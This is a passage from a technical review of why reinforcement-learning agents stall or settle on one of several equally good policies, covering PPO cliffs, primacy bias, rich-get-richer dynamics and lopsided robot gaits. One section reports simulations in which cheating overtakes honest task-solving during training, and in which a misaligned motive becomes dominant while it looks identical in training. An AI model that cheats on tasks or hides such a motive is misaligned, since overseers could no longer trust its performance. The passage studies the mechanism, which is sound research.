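Sullivan and colleagues tested whether the cliffs were more than a plotting artefact by resuming training from 12 policies that faced a cliff and 12 that did not. They used PPO and an older method, A2C (advantage actor-critic), which lacks PPO's limit on updates. In one configuration, A2C lost 7.0% of its reward at the cliffs and gained 4.4% elsewhere. PPO's reward changed by no more than 0.4% in any configuration.

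Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cliffs affect PPO less. However, even away from the cliffs, PPO barely improved the policies, so it may have avoided collapse only because it hardly changed them. They call the comparison preliminary and note that some of their settings were not well tuned. A cliff explains a sudden collapse better than a lasting preference for a worse solution, because a smaller step along the same gradient would have stopped before the edge.

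### Noisy neighbourhoods and fractal landscapes

A policy can perform well while others with almost the same weights fail. In a study of simulated robots, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues call a region of weight space where this happens a *noisy neighbourhood*. *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and Gill, 2026) describes that study as using the return landscape to steer policies away from these regions and make them more robust.

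*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures the width of a policy's neighbourhood by making 64 randomly perturbed copies of the policy and finding the distance at which half of them no longer solve the task. Across thirteen control and gridworld settings, evolution strategies, which learn by comparing perturbed copies of a network, typically found policies with wider neighbourhoods than PPO did. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the ratio of widths ranged from 2.2 to 5.7 depending on the cut-off, but it suggests that the width of a policy's neighbourhood depends on the training method as well as on the task.

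In some systems, the return can remain jagged at every scale. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, give an example in which the state is a single number s. Suppose the policy doubles s at every step until it reaches a limit of 1, the cost of each step is the size of s, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that starts at exactly zero stays there and has a total cost of zero. If it starts at one millionth, s reaches the limit after 20 steps, and the total cost is about 1.4 out of a possible 10. If it starts a million times closer to zero, s reaches the limit only 20 steps later, and the total cost is still about 0.17.

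Nearby paths in this system separate at an exponential rate λ, here ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per step, while discounting shrinks later costs at the rate −ln γ ≈ 0.105. When λ is the larger of the two, a small shift δ can change the total cost in proportion to δ^k, with

k = −ln γ / λ.

In the example, k is about 0.15. Whenever k is below 1, the ratio of the change in cost to the shift grows without limit as the shift shrinks, so the slope may not exist. Wang and colleagues prove that, at least for deterministic policies, the same exponent limits how smoothly the cost is guaranteed to change with the policy's weights. Training may then have no gradient to follow, although the learning curve could look the same as at a local optimum.

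The theorem shows that such landscapes can occur, but not that a given robot has one. It also assumes episodes that never end. Wang and colleagues show that the return is smooth when episodes have finitely many steps and the physics is smooth, although it can still be too steep for any practical step size.

### The algorithm climbs a different surface

PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) do not climb the return landscape directly. They maximise a *surrogate objective*, the average of

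(π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) · A(s, a)

over recorded situations s and actions a. The fraction compares the probability of an action under the new and old policies. A is the action's *advantage*, an estimate of how much better it is than the old policy's average behaviour in that situation. The recorded situations come from the old policy, so the surrogate assumes that the new policy would visit the same situations equally often.

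In the pillar room with two right turns, suppose the agent makes the first turn with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.5. Its expected return is about 0.34. Making both turns with certainty would raise the return to 0.43, but the surrogate predicts a drop of 0.10. It weights the improvement at the second turn by how often the old policy reached that turn, which was one episode in ten. The surrogate is reliable only for small changes to the policy.

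In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues compared the surfaces of the surrogate objective and the true return for a simulated humanoid. Early in training, the two roughly agreed. Later, with the usual amount of data, steps that improved the surrogate often lowered the true return. With several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's steps matched the true return much better, but PPO's steps still lowered it.

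The gradient estimates were also poor. Standard implementations base each estimate on about 2,000 recorded actions, and these estimates agreed only weakly with one based on ten million. The agreement weakened as training progressed and was sometimes zero or negative. The agents kept improving anyway, so poor estimates don't always stop learning. But either the estimates or the surrogate could cause a stall late in training.

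Many algorithms estimate advantages with a *critic*, a second network that predicts the return from each situation. In the same study, the critic for a simulated walker fitted its own training targets well but missed the true returns by about 50%. Several studies have therefore examined the critic's loss surface.

This surface keeps changing because the critic's targets depend on the policy, which changes during training. Liu and colleagues hold fixed the situations and targets from the last training episode, then plot the critic's error over the plane in which its weights varied most during training. They measure how sharply the error rises around the final weights, how large the low-error region is, and how much the curvature differs between directions. In pole balancing and spacecraft control, stable and unstable runs produced visibly different surfaces. The group extended the method to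 agents that learn from stored experience in Liu, Guo and Gill (2026), *Adapting Critic Match Loss Landscape Visualization to Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, and to the policy network in Liu, Guo and Gill (2026), *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*.

The frozen surface differs from the one the critic descended during training, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A low point on it also doesn't indicate whether the policy is good, since a critic can perfectly predict a bad policy's low returns.

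A critic can also cause a policy to get stuck. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) studies policies that output a single action and adjust it to raise the critic's score. In a restricted version of pendulum balancing, the score had several peaks across the possible actions, and the policy got stuck at a lower one. In the original version, the score had a single peak, and one policy was enough to find it. The lower peaks are local optima over actions in one state, and they need not be local optima of the true return over the network's weights.

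### Skills that compete for data

An agent can also stall where there is no local optimum, because its behaviour determines what it learns next. In Schaul and colleagues' two-situation problem, the network has one weight for each situation and a shared weight that favours the same action in both. The correct actions differ, so whatever the shared weight learns in one situation hurts in the other. If J₁ and J₂ are the two success probabilities, then under the exact gradient J₁ changes at the rate

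2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂),

and the rate for J₂ is the same with the two exchanged. The first term is what the agent learns from the situation itself, and the second is the interference from the other situation.

If the agent starts with a success probability of 0.1 in the first situation and 0.5 in the second, these change at rates of about −0.006 and +0.103. The agent gets worse in the first situation while it masters the second, and must then learn the first from an even lower success rate. Without the shared weight, both would improve from the start. Schaul and colleagues show that when both success rates are low, more than half of the starting points lead to such one-sided learning.

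In one set of simulations, 20% of ordinary runs crossed a plateau where the rate of improvement fell to 0.00001 or less. Giving each situation its own network removed the plateaus, as did training on uniformly random actions instead of the agent's own. With eight situations, agents typically learned a few together and the rest one by one, and the plateaus grew exponentially longer.

Both explanations apply here. The return landscape contains the saddle, but the agent's early successes determine whether training passes close enough to it to be delayed for long. The evidence comes from these small problems, and Schaul and colleagues only conjecture that the same mechanism causes plateaus in Atari games. They also note that some agents that learn many tasks at once show no visible plateaus.

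### When early experience spoils later learning

Many agents store past experience in a *replay buffer* and train on it repeatedly. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this can make a network fit its earliest data so closely that it learns badly from later data. They call this *primacy bias*.

In an extreme test, the algorithm updated an agent's networks 100,000 times on 100 data points from a simulated four-legged robot before normal training began. The agent had not recovered after almost a million further steps. An otherwise identical agent without this early phase learned normally.

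A second experiment separated the effect of the network from that of its data. The researchers trained an agent with nine updates per step, which is enough to make it perform poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with fresh weights and the same settings. The new agent improved quickly and approached the best performance on the task. The failing agent had therefore collected useful data but could not learn from it. The new agent also gathered its own experience, so the old data alone may not have been sufficient, but they did not prevent learning.

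Nikishin and colleagues turned this into a remedy by periodically resetting some or all of an agent's layers to random weights while keeping the buffer. Performance drops after each reset and usually recovers within a few thousand steps. The table gives average scores across tasks, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Algorithm and tasks | What the researchers reset | Without resets | With resets |
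|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last layer of five | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | All layers | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | Last three layers of seven | 569 | 762 |

The gains are between 26% and 34%, although the uncertainty ranges for SAC overlap. Resets helped a hopping robot and a humanoid but made no lasting difference to a running robot that already learned reliably. These results are from small networks in 2022, so they show that the effect exists but not how large it is in current systems.

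### What a successful reset reveals

If an agent starts learning again after a reset with the same buffer, the problem must lie in the old weights or the optimiser's running statistics, which Nikishin and colleagues also reset, rather than in the environment or a lack of useful data. Fresh weights are not enough without the stored data, since performance suffered badly when they periodically emptied the buffer.

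However, a network that improves after a reset may still have been stuck in a local optimum. Restarting from new random weights moves it to a different point on the landscape, which is a standard way to escape local optima. The improvement shows that the network could reach a better solution from another starting point with the available data.

A reset that fails to restart learning is even harder to interpret. In the corridor that requires twenty correct choices, an agent that never finds the reward fills its replay buffer with failed attempts, and a fresh network can't learn the route from those.

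Old weights can also hinder training through *loss of plasticity*, a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. If the input to a ReLU unit has become negative in every situation, the unit always outputs zero, and the gradient for its incoming weights is zero too. Tanh units lose their gradient more gradually. Their slope is 1 at an input of 0 but about 0.00018 at 5, so the weights that feed them receive a gradient about 5,500 times smaller. Schaul and colleagues mention saturated units like these as one reason networks that learn tasks one after another can run out of capacity early.

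Loss of plasticity can even create a local optimum. If every unit in a layer is inactive and no connection bypasses the layer, the policy behaves the same way in every situation. Once training has found the best such behaviour, no small change to the weights increases the return. The policy is then at a local optimum, but it got there because earlier training switched the units off.

Primacy bias and loss of plasticity are hard to tell apart with a reset, because a fresh network has neither. A more specific test is to train the old network and a fresh one on the same new set of correct answers. If the old network learns them more slowly, it has lost plasticity.

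*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* reports late failures that would fit this explanation. Its agents learn a series of tasks, and 27% of PPO's saved policies from the last five tasks failed to solve their task, compared with 3% for a genetic algorithm, which copies and mutates the best networks. But showing that PPO had lost plasticity would also require comparing it with fresh PPO networks on the same tasks.

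## When several policies are equally good, what decides which one is learned?

If two actions are equally good but one starts out slightly more probable, the ordinary policy gradient increases its probability until it is chosen almost every time. An agent can therefore learn to always pass a centred pillar on the left without any architectural preference for that side. A suboptimal local optimum cannot explain this behaviour, because always passing on the left loses no reward.

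### How a small lead grows

Suppose the agent can go left, go right or walk into the pillar, for rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Each action has its own logit, so the policy's structure favours neither side. The agent starts by choosing these actions with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, which gives an average reward of 0.5.

The ordinary gradient changes each logit at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage over the average reward. The rates are 0.15 for left, 0.10 for right and −0.25 for the third action. Left and right have the same advantage, but the agent goes left more often, so the left logit rises faster and the gap between the two logits widens.

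This never reverses. If a and b are two best actions with reward r*, the gap between their logits changes at the rate

d(θ_a − θ_b)/dt = (p_a − p_b)(r* − R).

The first factor is positive whenever a is more probable than b. The second is positive as long as the agent sometimes takes a worse action, which a softmax policy always does. So once a is more probable than b, the gap between them keeps growing. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ratio p_a/p_b also keeps increasing. This effect is known as *rich-get-richer* dynamics.

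The ratio could still level off, for example at 80 to 20. Barzdukas and colleagues leave this question open, but two quantities that stay constant during training answer it. Write Z for the sum of e^(θ_j) over all actions, so that p_a = e^(θ_a)/Z. Then

d(e^(−θ_a))/dt = −e^(−θ_a) · p_a(r* − R) = −(r* − R)/Z.

The right-hand side is the same for b, so e^(−θ_b) − e^(−θ_a) never changes. If each logit starts as the logarithm of its probability, this difference is 1/0.2 − 1/0.3, or about 1.67. The sum of all the logits is also constant, because their rates of change add up to zero.

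Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the probability of walking into the pillar falls to zero. If the left logit, θ_a, levelled off, the right logit, θ_b, would too, since it is always lower. Because the logits have a constant sum, the pillar's logit would then also level off, and its probability could not fall to zero. So θ_a grows without limit and e^(−θ_a) shrinks to zero. This leaves e^(−θ_b) at 1.67, so θ_b levels off at about −0.51. The probability of going left therefore approaches one.

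In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for any number of equally good answers. They study an idealised version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method for training language models that compares each answer with others to the same question. The correct answer that starts out most probable ends up with all the probability. Among equally bad answers, the most probable one loses probability fastest, so their probabilities become more even.

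In the pillar example, training takes a long time to reach the limit. The table shows approximately how training progresses with exact gradients and a step size of 1.

| Steps | Average reward | Goes left | Goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.945 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.987 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 1,100 | 0.9995 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 35,000 | 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

After 50 steps the agent can gain almost no more reward, but about one in five of its successful trips still goes to the right. Much of the imbalance develops later, while the learning curve looks flat.

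### The same tie under other update rules

The natural policy gradient removes the factor p_i, so the three logits change at rates of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The left and right logits rise at the same rate, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at three to two. Training ends with the agent going left 60% of the time and right 40%.

An entropy bonus pulls the probabilities of the two actions towards equality by adding τ times the policy's entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i, to the reward. With the natural gradient, the gap between the two logits shrinks at a rate of τ times its current size. If τ is 0.1 and the step size is 1, the gap halves about every seven steps.

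With the ordinary gradient, the bonus takes longer to work. At the starting probabilities and τ = 0.1, the left logit rises at a rate of 0.155 and the right at 0.112, so the gap still grows at first. It starts to close once the agent rarely hits the pillar and the rich-get-richer effect has weakened, at a rate of about 2τ·p_a·p_b times its size. That rate is 25 times lower when the agent goes right 1% of the time than when the split is nearly even, so a bonus that begins late in training may barely change a lopsided policy.

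From the same starting point, the three methods lead to splits of 100 to 0, 60 to 40 and 50 to 50, all with an average reward of almost exactly 1. The difference between the first two is entirely due to optimiser bias, since both methods maximise the same objective. The third method's entropy bonus changes the objective, so its effect is different in kind from optimiser bias.

Many practical algorithms modify the ordinary gradient. Rad and colleagues find that PPO's clipping has no first-order effect when the steps are small, so rich-get-richer dynamics should remain. Training behaves like the natural gradient if each update instead has a penalty based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the new and current policies, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ.

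### Breaking an exact tie

If left and right start with the same probability, the exact gradient keeps them equal. However, any small difference between their probabilities grows, and an algorithm that learns from sampled attempts soon produces one.

Suppose that, in a batch of eight attempts, the agent happens to go left three times, right once and into the pillar four times. The average reward is 0.5, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.5. With a step size of 1, the update averaged over the batch raises the left logit by about 0.19 and the right by about 0.06, which makes left 1.13 times as probable as right. With a step size of 4, left becomes 1.65 times as probable, and the next batch will probably contain more left turns.

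Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, simulated this process in 2026, starting every run from an exact tie. It used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each attempt with the other attempts in its batch. With small batches and large steps, the runs ended with widely different mixtures of the two best actions, and the differences were smaller with large batches and small steps. The simulations changed batch size, step size and the number of steps together, so they don't show how much each one matters.

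In Rad and colleagues' formula for the sampling noise, the random part of each update is proportional to the step size and to one over the square root of the batch size. Making batches four times as large therefore halves the noise. Making steps a quarter of the size also halves the total noise over a run. The run then needs four times as many steps, but their random errors are independent and partly cancel.

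The noise fades as the agent improves, provided that training compares attempts with each other. If all eight attempts succeed, each has zero advantage, and the policy doesn't change. Without a baseline, every success makes the chosen action more probable, so the balance between left and right keeps drifting at random even after the agent has solved the task. The drift is slowest when one action is rare, so the policy strongly favours one action much of the time.

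Exact ties are unusual outside toy problems, but near ties behave similarly at first, because a slightly worse action can increase its lead if it starts out more common. Geodesic gives the example of an AI that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but cheat on all of them. If cheating is rare enough at the start, training with the exact gradient first makes honest solutions dominant, but with enough further training cheating becomes dominant instead.

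### Motives that training cannot distinguish

Two policies can also be equally good because they behave identically in training. An agent in a room with a pillar might go left because it steers around the pillar on that side, or because it follows the left-hand wall. Both rules produce the same path and reward in the training room, but the paths and rewards may differ if someone opens a door in the left wall.

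Geodesic simulated a policy that mixes three fixed motives. One usually fails at the task. The other two, which it calls aligned and misaligned, succeed equally often in training but behave differently outside it. Training changes only how often the agent acts on each motive. The reward for a motive is the average reward of the actions it produces, so the maths is the same as for left, right and pillar.

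The researchers varied the initial proportions of the two successful motives, and the one that started out more common became dominant. All the runs looked identical in training, but only the run that had started with more of the aligned motive behaved well outside it. A perfect training record would therefore give no evidence about which motive had become dominant.

This result depends on the assumption that motives are separate and unchanging. A real network could alter a motive during training or learn one that combines several. Geodesic stresses that its models illustrate a possible mechanism and don't prove that it operates in language models. However, Barzdukas and colleagues found a similar effect in language models they had trained to contain mixtures of motives.

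### Algorithms that keep several good actions

Under some algorithms, an agent provably never abandons any optimal action. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) studies one such algorithm on tasks with many steps. A critic estimates the value of each action, and the update adds these estimates to the logits. For a tabular policy, this is the natural policy gradient. All weights start at zero, so every action is equally likely at first.

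They compare the agent with the most random of the optimal policies, which chooses with equal probability among all the best actions in each situation. With high probability, the KL divergence from this reference policy to the agent's policy never exceeds

ln k + 1/(1 − γ)²,

where k is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor. The divergence would be infinite if the agent completely stopped taking one of the best actions, so the bound rules this out. The algorithm has no entropy bonus or other explicit incentive to explore, so the effect comes from the update rule and the uniform starting policy.

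The bound still allows very lopsided behaviour. With three actions and a discount factor of 0.9, it is about 101. An agent that repeatedly faces only the choice at the pillar could go right as rarely as once in 10⁸⁸ times without exceeding the bound. Hu and colleagues call the bias weak because it keeps the agent within some distance of the most random optimal policy but does not necessarily lead it there. The proof also assumes that rewards and transitions are linear functions of the agent's observations, which is seldom true of tasks that need deep networks.

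The agent may end up favouring one of two equally good actions because they weren't equally good for it early in training. Suppose the two routes around the pillar are mirror images, but the agent initially crashes more often on the right. If the critic's estimate for going right is 0.1 lower than for going left over ten updates with a step size of 1, the left logit gains a lead of 1, which makes going left 2.7 times as probable as going right. The natural gradient doesn't remove this lead once the agent has mastered both routes. Early differences in skill can therefore leave a permanent preference even without rich-get-richer dynamics.

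### Optimisers and the kind of solution

The choice of optimiser affects a network's weights as well as its action probabilities. Pascanu and colleagues argue that the optimiser limits which functions a network learns, out of all those it can represent. One of their examples is an update rule that multiplies the change in each weight θ by |θ|^β, with β above zero. Small weights then barely change, so learning relies on weights that are already large, and the network becomes *sparse*, with most weights close to zero. Training is slower and needs more careful tuning, but the method that inspired this rule produced networks that still performed well after researchers removed most of their weights.

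An example with two weights shows how this decides between equally good solutions. Suppose a network outputs θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and the two inputs are always equal in training. Only the sum of the weights then affects performance. If the weights start at 0.1 and 1 and the best sum is 2.1, plain gradient descent increases both by 0.5, to 0.6 and 1.5. With β = 1, both weights grow by the same factor, to about 0.19 and 1.91. Both networks are perfect in training. If the second input later drops to zero while the first stays at 1, the network trained with plain gradient descent outputs 0.6 and the other outputs about 0.19.

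Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that optimiser bias is hard to separate from architectural bias. Replacing each weight in the network's formula with a power of a new parameter can have the same effect on what the network learns as changing the update rule, though engineers would call the first a change to the model and the second a change to the optimiser. The experiments also use image classifiers, so they don't measure how much the optimiser affects what an agent learns from reward.

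### What symmetry predicts over many seeds

If nothing in the training setup distinguishes left from right, a single run can still produce an agent that always goes left. But over many seeds, left-going and right-going agents must be equally common. This holds under four conditions:

- **Task:** mirrored behaviour earns the same reward, and each training situation is as common as its mirror image.
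- **Architecture:** for every setting of the weights, another setting makes the network behave as its mirror image.
- **Initial weights:** these two settings are equally likely at the start.
- **Update rule:** mirrored weights and mirrored experience lead to mirrored new weights.

Every training run that ends with a left-going agent has a mirror-image run, which starts from the mirrored weights and in which every situation and chosen action is mirrored. Under the first three conditions, this second run is exactly as likely as the original. Under the fourth, its weights remain the mirror image of the original's after every update, so it ends with a right-going agent.

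The architecture condition requires only that if the network can learn a lopsided behaviour, it can also learn the mirror image. An individual network can still treat left and right differently. The condition on the update rule is easy to satisfy when mirroring only swaps weights or changes their signs, as flipping an image filter from left to right does. In that case, both plain gradient ascent and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, satisfy it.

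A consistent preference across seeds therefore means that at least one of the four conditions fails, though it doesn't identify which one. With few seeds, chance can also produce a run of similar outcomes. In a symmetric setup, five out of five agents choose the same side about 6% of the time, and ten out of ten about 0.2%. A split at least as uneven as eight to two occurs about 11% of the time, so an eight-to-two split is weak evidence of an asymmetry.

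What the seed changes also matters. If every run starts from the same weights and only the sampling differs, the initial weights are not symmetric, because their mirror image never occurs. All the agents may then go left because of an accident of those weights. Chen and colleagues trained simulated vehicles that developed passing conventions. If chance alone explains these conventions, then in a large set of vehicles with fresh initial weights, about half should keep left and the rest should keep right.

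### How ordinary design choices break the symmetry

Image padding can violate the architecture condition. Suppose an image has six columns and the programmer adds a column of zeros on each side. A filter three columns wide that moves two columns at a time first covers the left-hand zeros and columns 1 and 2, then columns 2 to 4, then columns 4 to 6. It never reaches the zeros on the right. Flipping the filter doesn't reverse this, because the filter still covers the same positions. With seven columns, the last position covers columns 6 and 7 and the right-hand zeros, so the symmetry returns. This uneven use of padding causes the lopsided filters that Alsallakh and colleagues found in image classifiers.

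Pooling can have a similar effect. A pooling layer shrinks a picture, for example by keeping only the largest value in each pair of columns. In a gridworld with five columns, the layer pairs column 1 with 2 and column 3 with 4, and under a common default setting it ignores column 5. If this layer comes first, the agent can see a goal at the left-hand edge but not one at the right-hand edge. A gridworld with six columns would avoid the problem.

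The way a programmer encodes the actions can make an agent more likely to learn to go one way than the other. Suppose the agent can turn left, turn sharply left or turn right, and all three get it around the pillar. An untrained network that gives them equal probabilities goes left two-thirds of the time. If training then amplifies chance differences in sampling until one action dominates, each action is equally likely to become the dominant one, and about two-thirds of training runs produce an agent that goes left.

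The order in which actions are listed can also affect which policy is learned. Some agents learn a score for each action and take the one with the highest score, and programs often break ties by choosing the action listed first. If all scores start at zero and "left" is listed first, the agent goes left on its first attempt. If it reaches the goal, the score for left rises and the agent goes left again. Unless the algorithm sometimes makes it try other actions, it will go left with every random seed.

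The way a continuous action is encoded can also affect which of several equally good policies a network learns. If a steering angle runs from 0 to 360 degrees, a slight right turn is 10 and a slight left turn is 350. A network whose initial outputs are close to zero can produce 10 more easily than 350. Encoding the angle from −180 to 180 puts the two turns at equal distances from zero.

A small asymmetry can produce a strong preference across seeds. Suppose padding makes the left logit start 0.1 higher than the right on average, and training amplifies whichever lead each agent starts with. If random initial weights make the starting gap vary with a standard deviation of 1, about 54% of agents end up going left. If the standard deviation is 0.05, about 98% do, although the average gap is still 0.1.

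## Why do simulated walkers learn lopsided gaits?

Simulated walkers often limp even though their bodies are symmetric. One leg takes longer steps, or one foot always stays in front. Experiments that impose symmetry suggest more than one cause, although researchers often blame a local optimum. Some lopsided gaits earn less reward than even ones, while others earn as much or more. The architecture rarely forces a limp, since the same network usually learns a more even gait when only its training data or loss changes.

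Researchers often call a gait a local optimum because of how it looks. *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning*, for example, describes a simulated humanoid's arm-flailing as a probable local optimum because it looks inefficient. Abdolhosseini, Ling and colleagues (2019) write in *On Learning Symmetric Locomotion* that reinforcement learning is prone to "undesired asymmetric local minima". They also suggest that learning lopsided policies first might help in reaching the best symmetric ones, in which case enforcing symmetry would do harm.

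### A lopsided policy can be optimal

To mirror a walker's situation, a program swaps the readings of the left and right joints and reverses sideways speeds. If M stands for this operation on situations, and for the matching one on actions, a policy π is *equivariant* when

π(M s) = M π(s)

for every situation s. If such a policy steps out with the right leg after a push from the left, it steps out with the left leg after a push from the right.

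In a symmetric task, at least one optimal policy is equivariant. Su, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control*, and Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy*, give this as a reason to build equivariance into a robot's network. But lopsided policies can be optimal too. At the centred pillar, always passing on the left earns the same return as choosing a side by tossing a fair coin, although only the coin toss is equivariant. So we have to compare the returns of limping and symmetric gaits to know whether a limp lowers the return.

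An equivariant policy can also produce a lopsided gait. Suppose a policy always keeps the front foot in front, whichever foot that is. This rule treats both feet alike, but a walker that starts with its left foot ahead will keep it there. Abdolhosseini and colleagues warn of such staggered gaits and note that a gallop is lopsided in the same way because one foot leads.

### Four ways to impose symmetry

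Abdolhosseini and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with four methods:

- **Mirrored data:** the algorithm adds a mirrored copy of every recorded situation and action, with the same reward.
- **Added loss:** training penalises the squared difference between π(s) and M π(M s). This method comes from Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*.
- **Mirrored phase:** a clock runs through each gait cycle. In the second half of the cycle, the network receives the mirrored situation and the program mirrors its action.
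- **Symmetric network:** the same subnetwork f controls both legs, computing f(s, M s) for one and f(M s, s) for the other. Mirroring the situation swaps the two inputs, so it also swaps the legs' actions, whatever the weights are.

Mirrored data and the added loss both leave the ordinary network's architecture unchanged. If either one removes a limp, the architecture did not force that limp, because the same network could learn an even gait.

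If training on mirrored data makes a lopsided gait symmetric, that doesn't show the lopsided gait earned less reward, because mirrored data also even out choices between equally rewarded options. Suppose an agent earns the same reward for passing a pillar on either side, and passes on the left with probability p. A successful left turn raises the left logit in proportion to 1 − p, and its mirrored copy lowers it in proportion to p. The net change is proportional to 1 − 2p, which is negative whenever the agent favours the left. Training therefore moves the agent towards choosing each side equally often, although this earns no extra reward.

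If training on mirrored data doesn't correct a lopsided gait, the cause may be the algorithm. PPO's objective typically stops pushing an action's probability up once it is about 20% higher than under the old policy. If a lopsided policy would take the mirrored action only 1% of the time, the push stops at about 1.2% in a single update. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) avoids this problem by using the original action's old probability for its mirrored copy too. Its four-legged robot had learned to climb obstacles only forwards, and turned round whenever it faced one backwards. Adding data mirrored both front to back and left to right solved this.

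### More even gaits, but not always more reward

Abdolhosseini and colleagues ran each method five times on each of four tasks. Walker2D is a two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane. Walker3D is a humanoid that walks to randomly placed targets, and Stepper puts the same body on blocks of varying height and spacing. In Cassie, a model of a real two-legged robot earns reward for imitating a recorded walk.

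One of their measures of asymmetry compares the total torque of the two legs, X_R and X_L:

200 · |X_R − X_L| / (X_R + X_L).

This index is 0 when both legs work equally hard, about 67 when one works twice as hard as the other, and 200 when one does nothing. It can miss a limp because extra work by the right hip may be offset by extra work by the left knee. The *phase-portrait index* instead compares how the same joint moves on each side. It shifts one leg's cycle in time until the two match as closely as possible, then averages the remaining differences in position and speed.

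The table gives the phase-portrait index, where lower means more even.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Mirrored data | Added loss | Mirrored phase | Symmetric network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 1.06 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Walker3D | 2.16 | 1.61 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Stepper | no steady gait | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Cassie | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

By this measure, every method made the gait more even in the three tasks where ordinary PPO produced a steady gait to compare with. The torque index sometimes gives a different result. In Walker3D it is 10.6 for the symmetric network and 6.4 for ordinary PPO, so a policy that treats both sides exactly alike can still use more torque in one leg than the other.

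The effect on reward was much less consistent. In Walker3D, ordinary PPO ended with a higher return than any of the symmetry methods, although its gait was the least even. Either a lopsided gait suits that reward, or the symmetry methods made learning harder. Either way, the experiment gives no evidence that ordinary PPO was stuck at a worse solution.

In Walker2D, a symmetric network that shares weights within each layer clearly outperformed everything else, including ordinary PPO. This network is an alternative to the one in the table. Both are exactly equivariant, so the difference in their performance must come from how they are built and trained.

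Symmetry helped most clearly in Stepper, where ordinary PPO made no forward progress in any of its five runs and mostly paused at the start or fell after a step or two. However, this was a failure to walk at all rather than a limp. Symmetry also helped in Cassie, but there the reward itself favours an even gait because the recorded walk is symmetric.

Yu and colleagues found more direct signs that a limp can reduce reward. They trained walkers with virtual forces that held them upright and pushed them forward, and gradually removed this help. With the forces alone, a two-legged walker learned to walk and run, but unevenly. When the added loss was also used, it learned faster and moved more evenly, and its average torque when walking fell from 2.98 to 2.01. The reward subtracts 0.4 times the torque, so the uneven walk lost about 0.39 more per step on this term, compared with a bonus of 4 per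 step for staying upright. The uneven walk was therefore suboptimal unless it made up the difference on speed or balance.

Training without the loss was also slower and might have found the better gait later, so this doesn't establish a local optimum. Abdolhosseini and colleagues also point out that, in Yu and colleagues' own results, adding the loss without the helping forces did not significantly improve on ordinary PPO and made one humanoid task worse.

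A higher return with mirrored data is also ambiguous because mirroring doubles the amount of data. Mishra, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting learning using symmetry in a biologically-inspired domain*, found that mirrored data made a simulated quadruped learn faster when data were scarce. Extra data could speed up learning even if the quadruped would never have limped.

### Recent robots, in simulation and on hardware

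Su and colleagues compared ordinary PPO, mirrored data and an equivariant network on four-legged robots that had to stand on their hind legs, push doors or dribble a ball. They used three seeds per method. The equivariant network had the highest training return in all four tasks, but its lead varied and was only 1.1% in dribbling. When walking up a slope on two legs, the robot with ordinary PPO stepped backwards, slipped and covered only half the distance in the same time.

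When the robots had to turn while standing, ordinary PPO always learned to keep one foot ahead of the other. The right foot was ahead with two random seeds and the left with the third. This would fit both sides working equally well and chance deciding between them early in training, although three runs are too few to rule out a moderate preference for one side. Chance doesn't explain the staggered stance itself, since it appeared in every run.

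The door-pushing results are harder to interpret. Ordinary PPO trained only on right-handed doors opened almost no left-handed ones. It averaged 43% success across both kinds, or about 87% on right-handed doors if the test used equal numbers of each. When trained on both kinds, it averaged only 61%. The network could evidently learn to open one kind of door well, but did worse when it had to learn both.

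Interference between the two skills, as in Schaul and colleagues' two-situation problem, could explain this drop. An equivariant network should avoid the interference because it treats left- and right-handed doors as the same problem. Its best run opened 88% of doors, compared with 70% for the best run of an ordinary network trained on both kinds. But the equivariant network averaged only 66% after training on right-handed doors and 60% after training on both, and its results varied widely between seeds.

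Nie and colleagues trained a model of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 27 controlled joints, to follow speed commands. With an ordinary network, the robot's steps averaged 0.13 metres with one foot and 0.25 metres with the other. Its speed was off by an average of 16.4 cm/s, compared with 9.9 cm/s for an equivariant network. Adding a symmetry loss reduced the error to 13.9 cm/s (12.2 in the paper's text), but the robot still tended to drift left. The uneven gait therefore came with worse performance on the task the reward was meant to encourage.

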